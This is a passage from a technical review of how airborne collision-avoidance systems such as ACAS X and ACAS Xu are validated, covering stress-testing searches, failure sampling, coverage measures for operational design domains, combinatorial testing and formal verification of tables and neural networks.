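Zou and colleagues described an encounter between two drones with nine numbers, such as speeds, headings and the time to closest approach, and used a genetic algorithm to search for dangerous combinations. The algorithm starts with a random population, keeps the combinations that score best, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats. Each encounter was simulated 100 times with random noise. A run with a collision scored 10,000, and any other run scored 10,000/(1 + d), where d was the smallest distance between the drones, so an encounter scored highly if it repeatedly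 led to collisions or near misses. Five generations of 200 encounters took about five minutes on a laptop.

In most of the worst encounters, one drone approached another from behind, with one climbing and the other descending. These encounters ended in a collision in 80 to 90 of 100 runs, compared with fewer than five for a head-on encounter. Zou and colleagues suggest that the drones approach each other so slowly that the logic detects little danger until they are very close, when a small disturbance is enough to make them collide.

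The result applies to the reconstructed logic and not necessarily to the real ACAS Xu. Still, the pattern is worth checking, because the very close encounters in which ACAS Xa gave no RA during the European validation were also slow. EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety there, however. The genetic search ignores how often an encounter occurs, so it may score common and almost impossible situations equally.

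When each simulation takes a lot of computation, a statistical model that approximates the system can reduce the number of runs needed. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits such a model to past runs to predict where the system will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. It uses the model to choose the next run, then refits the model with the result.

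### Learning how to cause a failure

AST builds its tree for a single starting situation, so it has to start over for each new one, even one that is nearly identical. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, replaced the tree with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. They tested a prototype of ACAS sXu and counted a failure when two drones came within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically. The network found failures significantly more effectively than tree search. One likely reason is that a network that sets disturbances directly can adjust them gradually, which is impossible with seeds.

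Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, take this further with a failure policy, a rule that selects the disturbance most likely to lead to a failure from any given simulation state. On ACAS sXu, the policy controlled how each drone turned, climbed and accelerated when it was not following advice. The drones followed advice after a one-second delay. Lipkis and Agogino report that the policy produced a failure in 97% of its runs. Like the 18%, this figure measures how often the search finds failures, not how likely they are in operation. The result does show that ACAS sXu cannot protect drones whose movements an adversary chooses, even if they comply with its advice promptly.

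Lipkis and Agogino also prefer such automatic searches to scenarios designed by experts, because experts look where they expect trouble, so their tests are likely to confirm known weaknesses and overlook unknown ones. The penalty in the differential study is a mild example of the same problem, since it steered the search away from one type of failure on the developers' advice.

### Why a likely path is not a measure of risk

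Koren and colleagues point out that AST looks for the most likely failure, so the probability of that failure is an upper limit for every other one. This limit applies to each path separately, but not to their combined probability. Suppose the most likely failing path has a probability of three in a billion, and a different type of failure consists of 1,000 similar paths with a probability of one in a billion each. AST returns the first path, which accounts for only 0.3% of the risk.

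For aircraft, the simulator uses probability densities instead of probabilities, because turn rates and accelerations vary continuously and any exact value has a probability of zero. A density is a probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. The encounter with the mistimed climb has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. That number would be different if the model measured turns in degrees instead of radians, so its small size does not show that the risk is negligible.

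Lee and colleagues use densities only to compare failures, but Lipkis and Agogino object that even this comparison has no meaning. Their objection is strongest when the paths differ in length. The simulation stops at an NMAC, so the density of an encounter that fails after 36 seconds has 12 fewer factors than the density of one that fails after 48. A change of units that multiplies every second's density by ten raises the longer path's density by a factor of 10¹² relative to the shorter one's, and may reverse their order. If the paths have the same length and the same random quantities, the change doesn't affect their order, but the densities still don't account for how many similar paths surround each one.

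A failure policy can help estimate the probability of failure. Lipkis and Agogino sample disturbances from the policy, then correct for the resulting bias with importance sampling. They tested this on a simulated landing in gusty wind, where an aircraft fails if it drifts too far left or right. A formula gives the exact failure probability, 4.0 in 10 trillion, so plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion landings to find a single failure. After 25,000 training runs, the policy had learned both kinds of failure, and another 10 million runs gave an estimate of 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4.

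The estimate is remarkably close for so few runs, but the aircraft in the test did not steer. Lipkis and Agogino also found that partly trained policies, which miss some failures, consistently gave estimates that were too low, which would make a system look safer than it is.

### Sampling all the failures

If AST runs long enough, its ten best paths will be slight variations of one failure. To find all the ways a system fails, developers need a sample from the failure distribution, in which each failing path appears in proportion to its probability. A failing path x has probability p(x)/p in this distribution, where p is the total failure probability, and a path that does not fail has probability zero.

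Markov chain Monte Carlo can draw such a sample without knowing p. It starts from a known failure and makes a small random change to the path. If the new path does not fail, the method keeps the old one. If the new path fails and is at least as probable as the old one, the method moves to it. If the new path fails but is only half as probable, the method moves to it half the time. Over many steps, it visits each failure in proportion to its probability. But it has difficulty moving from one group of failures to another if every path between them is safe. Lipkis and Agogino reduce this problem by starting from the different failures that their policy has found.

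Newer methods use diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one on simulated paths labelled with how close each came to failing, and gradually shifts it towards generating failures. On five test problems, this method matched the true failure distribution better, found more varied failures and needed fewer simulations than the methods it was compared with.

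*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method. The diffusion model's samples scored 0.89 for density, a measure of how well they concentrate where real failures do, against 0.64 for cross-entropy. In one scenario, cross-entropy missed two prominent groups of failures. The diffusion model's coverage, roughly the share of real failures with a sample nearby, was 0.80, and most of the failures it missed were very rare. Calculating these scores required a large set of real failures from plain simulation. No such set exists for a system as reliable as ACAS X, so nobody could check a sample's completeness this way.

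### Grouping the failures

A long list of failures is of little use until someone sorts it. The ACAS X team sorted 18 encounters by eye, which would not be practical for thousands. Software can group paths that look alike, but Lipkis and Agogino note that it does this without using the model that produced them, so the groups may not match separate causes.

Describing each group in words is more readable. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, uses genetic programming to find descriptions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. These are statements such as "at some point between 10 and 15 seconds, the intruder turns at more than 4 degrees per second". The algorithm improves the statement until disturbances that satisfy it produce failures. An engineer can then consider whether real traffic ever does this, which is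 much harder to judge from a list of seeds.

All of these methods need a clear definition of failure. Collision avoidance uses the NMAC, but a driving system may get worse without crashing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) addresses such cases by comparing systems with each other, as differential AST does. It also restricts the search to realistic scenarios so that the problems it finds are likely to recur in use.

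### When a search finds nothing

AST found no NMAC from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starts. This result does not show whether NMACs were impossible from those starts or the algorithm missed them. It almost certainly missed some, because Lee and colleagues kept finding NMACs from more starts as they allowed more computing time.

AST can find only failures that the simulation allows, however long it runs. In these experiments the sensors had no errors and the pilots obeyed every RA, so AST could not have found an NMAC in which a pilot ignores one. But most of the remaining risk in Stroeve's simulations lay in such cases.

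*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows that surviving the worst cases generally does not guarantee that an automated driving system will survive easier ones. Engineers commonly assume this guarantee when testing hardware, but driving software may make a poor choice in an easy situation even after making a good one in a hard situation. The same could happen in a collision-avoidance system wherever a small change in the encounter leads to different advice.

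A search that finds no failures also gives no numerical limit on the risk, because the 3/n rule for random runs does not hold when an algorithm uses earlier runs to choose later ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that their method is good at finding faults but cannot provide statistical confidence that there are none, and they recommend using it alongside random simulation. Lipkis and Agogino suggest getting an upper limit from a separate set of random runs. In their landing example, 10 million such runs would almost certainly contain no failure and would give a limit of 3 in 10 million, about 750,000 times the true risk.

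## How much of the operating range has been tested?

Neither random simulation nor a search for failures shows which situations the tests left out. To find out, engineers need a stated range of conditions in which the system or component is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For collision avoidance, the ODD might include intruders up to 2,800 ft above or below and vertical speeds up to 3,200 ft per minute.

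Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide an operational design domain (ODD) into the ranges of its parameters and the relations between them. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Experts usually write the ODD early in a project, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes step-by-step processes for this. Carmakers tend to start from driving scenarios, whereas Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the data that an aircraft component will receive.

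### Two meanings of coverage

Test data are complete if every relevant combination of conditions appears in them. They are representative if conditions appear in the same proportions as in real operation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of real encounters happen at high altitude. A test set with 500 high-altitude and 500 low-altitude encounters includes both altitudes but in the wrong proportions. A set with 900 high-altitude and 100 low-altitude encounters has the right proportions but may well contain no example of a combination that occurs once in 5,000 encounters.

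An incomplete test set can miss faults. Even a test set that exposes every fault can give the wrong failure rate if it doesn't represent operating conditions, unless analysts reweight the results, as in importance sampling. EASA expects developers of machine-learned components to demonstrate that their test sets are both complete and representative.

### Why code coverage does not help

Software engineers traditionally measure how much of a program their tests execute. This works when different situations run different lines of code. A program that reads advice from a table runs the same few lines for every encounter, so a handful of tests can execute every line while reading only a few of the table's millions of entries.

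Neural networks have a similar problem. Modified condition/decision coverage, a strict criterion for aviation software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains that full coverage of a network is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function its neurons apply. With tanh, a smooth function, the code has no branches, so one test is enough. With the common ReLU function, each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible patterns.

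Researchers have therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set threshold. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) reports the main criticism, that tests can easily reach high coverage without showing that the network is resilient. More elaborate versions have not clearly solved this. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used 200 sets of 1,000 images containing different shares of adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool the network. A measure modelled on the aviation criterion tended to fall as the share of these inputs rose (correlation −0.54).

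*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that even a better measure of neuron activity would miss some gaps in the tests. High coverage means that the tests exercise features the network learned in training. If the training data lacked some kind of encounter, the network may have no neurons for it, and tests that also lack that encounter can still score highly.

### How the combinations multiply

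Engineers can instead measure coverage of the inputs by dividing each variable into ranges, called bins, and counting how many combinations of bins the tests reach. Seven variables with ten bins each have ten million combinations, and each additional variable with ten bins multiplies the total by ten.

Random tests cover these cells slowly. If all ten million are equally likely, a million tests reach only about 9.5% of them, and reaching every one takes about 167 million tests on average. It takes far more tests when encounters are drawn from an encounter model, because some cells are much rarer than others.

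### Testing pairs of values

Engineers can shrink the task by requiring only that every pair of values appears in some test. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Altitude | Changing vertical speed? | Turning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | No |
| 2 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Low | No | Yes |
| 4 | Low | Yes | No |

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun state that 20 variables with ten settings each have 10²⁰ combinations but need only 180 to 200 tests. But none of the four tests above includes an aircraft that is at low altitude, turning and changing its vertical speed, so they would miss a fault that needs all three conditions.

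Kuhn and Okun measured this loss on a small program from TCAS that calculates an advisory from 12 inputs. Other researchers had planted errors in copies of it, such as replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". Of the 41 copies, 38 contained distinct faults that affected the program. The table shows how many of these the tests had found as each larger set was added:

| Combinations covered | Input combinations in the set | Faults found so far |
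|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 20 |
| All groups of three | 405 | 28 |
| All groups of four | 1,375 | 34 |
| All groups of five | 4,220 | 38 |
| All groups of six | 10,902 | 38 |

Tests covering every pair of input values missed nearly half of the faults. Adding tests that covered larger groups, up to five values at a time, found them all with a small fraction of the possible combinations. The input values Kuhn and Okun list give 460,800 possible combinations, twice the total they state. Even that number depends on how they simplified the inputs beforehand. For instance, they reduced current vertical separation to three values (299, 300 and 601), so every test set would miss a fault that appears only at 450.

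The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn and Okun worked, found a similar pattern in other software. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures involve one or two factors and nearly all involve at most six. Testing every combination of values for each group of four to six factors can therefore be almost as good as testing everything, though this is not guaranteed.

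This rule describes errors in human-written programs, where the mistake is often a wrong condition on a few variables. A neural network mixes all its inputs in the first layer, so its errors may occupy a small region that depends on every input. EASA's draft method for confirming complete testing calls for evaluating performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. For a network with five inputs, testing all pairs could leave most combinations of all five untested.

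### How complete are the tests of a neural collision-avoidance system?

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried to count every relevant combination for VerticalCAS, a simplified research version of ACAS X in which neural networks choose the vertical advice. They began with five variables: relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Their choice of bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 combinations, or about 55 million.

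In their simulations the intruder always flew level, so they gave its vertical speed a single bin. They also gave the previous advisory a single bin because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This reduced the number of cells to 192,000.

In the second stage, they removed cells that they judged could not lead to a collision. Their aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, or about 53 ft per second, and a near mid-air collision requires a vertical distance below 100 ft. With *t* seconds left, the intruder therefore matters only if its relative altitude is at most

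100 + 53.3 × t feet

With ten seconds left, that is 633 ft. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from simulations run for other purposes. The data fell in 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6%). Many of the rows are successive moments of the same flights, which partly explains why they fill so few cells. The software also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

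The reduction probably removes some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues say it keeps them all. The previous advisory affects whether the system strengthens or reverses its advice, and some of the failures found in ACAS X and TCAS involved badly timed reversals. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if they keep moving apart. A wrong advisory from the network could send one back towards the other's altitude and cause a collision, and the team removed the cells in which a test would reveal this error.

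### Do the data have the right proportions?

In August 2026 the same group published a study of representativeness, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), also using 1.97 million rows. The study covered VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS. For each variable, the researchers chose a target distribution and compared the data with it.

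They first tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. It adds up the following quantity over all bins:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

If the proportions stay the same, χ² grows with the number of rows. Suppose the target is an even split between two bins and the data split 50.1% to 49.9%. With 10,000 rows, χ² is 0.04, far below the rejection threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows it is 7.9, and the test rejects a fit that is good enough for any practical purpose. The test likewise rejected the distribution of time to closest approach in VerticalCAS, even though it matched its target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but successive moments of one flight are not.

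The team therefore used two measures of how large a mismatch is. The first is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is the bin's share of the data. The result is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when very little of the data falls in a bin that the target includes. An empty bin would make the result infinite, so the team gave each empty bin a share of one in a million.

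The second measure, Cramér's V, removes the effect of the number of rows, n:

V = √(χ² / n)

An example with ten bins shows how the two measures differ. Suppose the target is even across the bins, but the data leave one bin empty and are spread evenly over the other nine. V is 0.33, which the team would call poor. The KL divergence is 1.06, above the team's failure threshold of 0.5. If empty bins were assigned a share of one in a thousand instead, the divergence would be 0.37, below the threshold, so whether the data fail depends partly on the arbitrary small share assigned to empty bins.

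The table gives the results for six of the eight variables. The other two, intruder speed and the time to closest approach in HorizontalCAS, scored "excellent" on both measures.

| Variable | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Bell curve | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Bell curve | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
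| Bearing to intruder | Even | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Even | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Distance to intruder | Even | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach (VerticalCAS) | Even | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

Data can span a wide range without covering it well. The relative altitude data span 93% of the permitted range, but most lie within 500 ft of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution is much more spread out.

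The measures give conflicting results for three variables. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence. But empty bins cannot be the main reason for the conflict on bearing, where they add only about 0.1 to a total KL divergence of 1.12.

A likelier reason is that the published values don't match the formula for V. In their discussion, the team describe dividing χ² by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins) as well as by n, and the published values fit that version. For the time to closest approach in VerticalCAS, V is 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows. The formula above would make χ² about 3, but the test rejected this fit, which with 100 bins requires a χ² of at least about 123. With the extra division, χ² comes to about 330, which is consistent with the rejection. The pass thresholds are meant for the formula without the extra division. Under that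 formula, V for altitude would be about 1.7, and all three disagreements would become failures on both measures.

Whether a variable passes also depends on the judgement of Stefani and colleagues, who adapted the thresholds from general statistical conventions and chose the target distributions from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They acknowledge that altitude and vertical speed fail partly because the targets are too broad, since realistic encounters concentrate near small altitude differences. An encounter model could supply better targets. Their rule is to evaluate a variable's divergence only if every bin contains data, and the four variables that fail do not meet that condition.

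Checking each variable separately would also miss errors like the one in the toy encounter network without arrows, where combinations of values were too rare but the individual values were not.

### Full coverage of what?

A coverage percentage also depends on how broadly a study defines the ODD. The completeness study used relative altitudes up to 1,500 ft, and the August study used relative altitudes up to 2,800 ft. In HorizontalCAS, the August study fixed the aircraft's own speed at 865 ft per second (about 512 knots), so even complete coverage of its ODD would leave slower aircraft untested. The August study also limited vertical speed to 3,200 ft per minute. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists the design maximum in the ACAS X standard as 10,000 ft per minute, about three times as high.

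Christensen and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on judgement by deriving the ODD from recorded data. A simple method would be to draw the tightest convex boundary around all recorded states, but this also encloses any gaps in the middle. Their method instead places a small bell-shaped bump on each recorded state. The bump has a height of 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 with distance. At any point x, the computer combines the heights of the bumps, a₁, a₂ and so on:

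A(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

If two bumps have heights of 0.5 and 0.4 at a point x, then A(x) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The point belongs to the ODD if A(x) exceeds a threshold. If engineers know of states that should be outside the ODD, the computer narrows nearby bumps until A(x) at those states is well below the threshold.

To test this, the team removed a region from the VerticalCAS data and checked whether each method would exclude it. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the bumps. Adding known outside states reduced this to 0.55%.

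The method was less successful at recovering the whole ODD. More than 99% of the points it accepted were inside the expert-defined ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test points inside that ODD for VerticalCAS and 46% for HorizontalCAS. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the range.

The team used held-out recorded states to set the threshold so that a new state from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD. This is not a 10% chance of failure. As Christensen and colleagues say, the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The assessment can also become circular if engineers derive the ODD from their test data and then measure how well those data cover it. Coverage then looks high because the calculation omits conditions that nobody recorded.

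### When can testing stop?

To judge whether testing is complete, Stefani and colleagues propose stopping when every remaining cell contains at least one data point. This rule is clear, but they call such coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a test can reach a cell without the system behaving correctly there. A weaker rule is to stop after covering all groups of a chosen size.

No general standard specifies how much of the operating range must be tested. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report from a research project for EASA, tried many methods of assessing data, with ACAS Xu among its test cases. None of the methods could measure the data's completeness or representativeness on its own, and all required expert analysis.

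Engineers cannot derive a limit on risk from the percentage of filled cells alone. The 97% of cells that the DLR data missed might account for almost all real encounters or almost none. If engineers draw encounters independently from a realistic model, they can estimate the share that falls in unreached cells by dividing the number of cells reached exactly once by the number of draws, a formula devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a million draws reach 2,000 cells exactly once, about 0.2% of future encounters will fall in cells that no test has reached.

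The system could also fail in cells that the tests did reach. Suppose engineers run one random test in each of the 76,416 cells and the system passes every time. If all the cells are equally common in service, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one failure in 25,000 encounters. But if one cell accounts for 1% of encounters, the limit rises to nearly 1%, because a single pass does not rule out failure in most of that cell. Tightening the limit requires more tests in the common cells, or a proof that the system behaves correctly throughout each cell.

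Statistical learning theory offers another kind of limit, on how much worse a trained model can perform in service than on its training data. One version given by EASA is

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of independent training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If d is 10,000, n is two million and δ is 5%, the limit allows the error rate to be up to 17 percentage points worse in service. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take more than 170 billion examples. EASA therefore considers such limits too loose for large networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large separate test set instead, where the model's flexibility does not matter. If the test cases are independent and none fails, the 3/n rule applies, with n now the number of test cases, regardless of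 what share of the cells they filled.

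## What can mathematical proof add?

A simulation covers only the encounters that analysts run. Formal verification proves that a model of a system has a property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that fall between the tested ones. Researchers have applied it to the ACAS X table and to neural networks that approximate such tables.

No proof can show that ACAS X prevents every near mid-air collision (NMAC), because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore looked for the situations in which an advisory is certain to work if the pilot follows it (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The FAA sponsored the study, and the researchers worked closely with the ACAS X developers.

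### When is an advisory safe?

Suppose two aircraft are in level flight, one of them d feet above the other, and the upper one receives an instruction to climb. Its pilot takes δ seconds to respond and then accelerates upwards at a constant rate a. The vertical gap can only grow, so the advisory is safe if the gap has reached 100 ft by the time t at which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally:

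d + ½ × a × (t − δ)² ≥ 100

If the gap is 80 ft, the aircraft needs another 20 ft. At an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, or about 8 ft per second squared, this takes 2.2 seconds after a five-second delay. The advisory is therefore safe if t is at least 7.2 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 800 ft per second, they must be at least 6,300 ft apart horizontally when the system issues the advisory.

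This assumes that the pilot flies level during the delay. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) also allow the pilot to accelerate the wrong way until the response begins. Five seconds of downward acceleration at a sixth of gravity would lower the aircraft by 67 ft and leave it descending at 27 ft per second. If it then accelerated upwards as before until it was climbing at 1,500 ft per minute, it would be 100 ft above the intruder 15.2 seconds after the advisory, which is more than double the warning time required when the pilot flies level during the delay.

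The safe region of an advisory is the set of intruder positions from which no permitted response leads to a near mid-air collision. For a climb advisory, the pilot follows the lowest permitted path by doing the least that the advisory requires. An intruder that stays far enough below this path is also clear of every steeper one.

### Proving safety for all permitted motion

During an encounter the system may change its advice and the pilot may vary the response. Jeannin and colleagues cover all these possibilities in differential dynamic logic, a formal language that combines sudden changes, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. In outline, their theorem is

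intruder in the safe region → [(advise; respond; fly)*] no NMAC

The star means the three steps can repeat any number of times. In each repetition, ACAS X keeps its advisory or switches to any other advisory whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly for any length of time. The square brackets mean the conclusion holds after every possible run.

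The proof rests on two facts: no point in the safe region is an NMAC, and no permitted step leads out of the region. Together they rule out an NMAC after any number of steps. The team checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program. KeYmaera X passed the algebra to Mathematica, so the result also depends on Mathematica.

The team described the safe region in two ways and proved them equivalent. One requires the intruder to be clear of the aircraft at every future moment. This description makes the proof simpler but is slow to evaluate. The other is a list of ordinary inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for generating the inequalities automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the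 two descriptions as a test case for rewriting a verified model while keeping its safety proof.

### Comparing the table with the theorem

The theorem does not depend on the table, so it can be reused for new versions of the table. To apply it to a development version called run 13, the team looked up the advisory for each of the table's 648,591,384,375 states and checked whether the intruder was in that advisory's safe region. The region already accounts for the rest of the encounter, so each check requires a short calculation rather than a simulation. The later comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

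With a three-second pilot delay, the 2015 comparison found 15.2 billion states (2.3%) in which the table's advice failed the check but another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% include states in which no advisory passes, so they are not all safe.

The 2016 paper counts both groups among the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force. With the same delay, about 15 billion states had a better advisory available, and another 11 to 12 billion had none that passed. Together they make up 13% to 14% of the states checked, but these percentages do not measure risk, because every state counts equally, however rarely it occurs in flight.

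ACAS X engineers considered many of the failures false alarms, since the system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to accept an advisory if a later one could still prevent an NMAC. The number of failures with a better alternative fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Some of these are probably harmless too, because the extended condition rejects some advice that would work.

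### What the developers learned

In one disagreement from the 2015 study, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and an intruder 1,200 ft above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and will be closest in 22 seconds. If both continue, the aircraft will pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. The table's advisory is not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately, the aircraft rises only another 155 ft while the intruder descends 1,111 ft, which leaves them 67 ft apart vertically.

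The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve. The 2016 paper describes a similar case that the ACAS X team had also found by simulation. The overlap supports the proof method but also means the flaw could be found without a proof. Other disagreements became stress tests for the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories.

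When the theorem and the table disagree, the table may still be right. The theorem assumes that the intruder flies straight, but an aircraft descending fast may be more likely to level off than to keep descending. Advice that fails if the intruder flies straight may then be the better choice on average.

The comparison also doesn't check the states between the stored ones, where ACAS X interpolates the costs. Suppose advisory A costs 0 at one stored state and 10 at the next, B costs 10 at the first and 0 at the second, and C costs 4 at both. Halfway between them, A and B each cost 5 and C still costs 4, so ACAS X chooses C, although C is not the best choice at either stored state. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification of the table.

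They proposed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself. Designers could penalise unsafe advisories when computing the table, or the system could add the penalty during flight or replace any advisory that fails the check with one that passes.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently, and proves that, under stated conditions, the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC), whatever the intruder does.

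The intruder's vertical acceleration must stay below a limit that the other aircraft can overcome, because nothing can guarantee escape from a more agile intruder. The game proof's conclusion is also weaker in one respect than that of Jeannin and colleagues, who proved that every response complying with a safe advisory works. The game proof shows only that a successful response exists, so a pilot could follow the advisory and still not choose that response.

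### Why use neural networks?

The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu needs a larger table than the vertical logic because its state has seven variables instead of five. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the raw output of the ACAS X optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while the latest versions of one manufacturer's flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

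Researchers therefore approximated an early version of the table by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. It has 300 neurons and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, so all 45 networks fit in less than 2.5 megabytes at four bytes per number.

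A network may give different advice from the table it replaces. A Safety Net avoids this by storing a list of the grid points where the network is wrong, with the correct advice for each. The system checks this list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it. In tests on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the networks matched at least 97% of the data. Together with the stored exceptions, they took up almost 1,000 times less space than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times less for VerticalCAS.

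This guarantees agreement at the grid points but not between them. An earlier Safety Net covered continuous regions by formally checking 304,000 boxes, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with the time to loss of vertical separation fixed at zero. The full ACAS X state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger than those of the two research systems. Even a network that reproduces a table perfectly also reproduces the table's mistakes.

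### How a solver checks a network

Other researchers check properties of the network directly. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the network must always advise an upward manoeuvre if both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. A solver has to prove that this holds for every combination of inputs in the stated ranges or find a combination that violates it.

The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to a linear formula that standard methods can handle. But 300 units have far too many on–off patterns to try each one, so the solver splits into cases only when necessary.

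A network with two units shows how this works. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The solver has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can output up to 1, so adding their separate limits gives 2, which is not enough. The solver then splits on the first unit:

- If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x, which is at most 1.
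- If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is −x, which is also at most 1.

Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. If a case were still undecided, the solver would split it again. This process is called branch and bound.

Reluplex, released in 2017, was the first solver of its type designed for deep networks. It first let the input and output of a unit break the ReLU rule, then repaired these violations one at a time, and split a unit into separate cases only if the repairs kept failing. Its developers tested it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which became a standard benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

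In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate limits on the network's outputs for many cases at once, and adjusts its approximations to tighten those limits before splitting the cases further. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months with an AI coding tool. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The large penalty matters because a faulty verifier could approve an unsafe network.

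The competition still includes the same 186 ACAS Xu checks, alongside networks of up to 138 million parameters. The difficulty of a check depends on more than network size. Many image properties concern small changes to one picture, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover wide ranges of five inputs.

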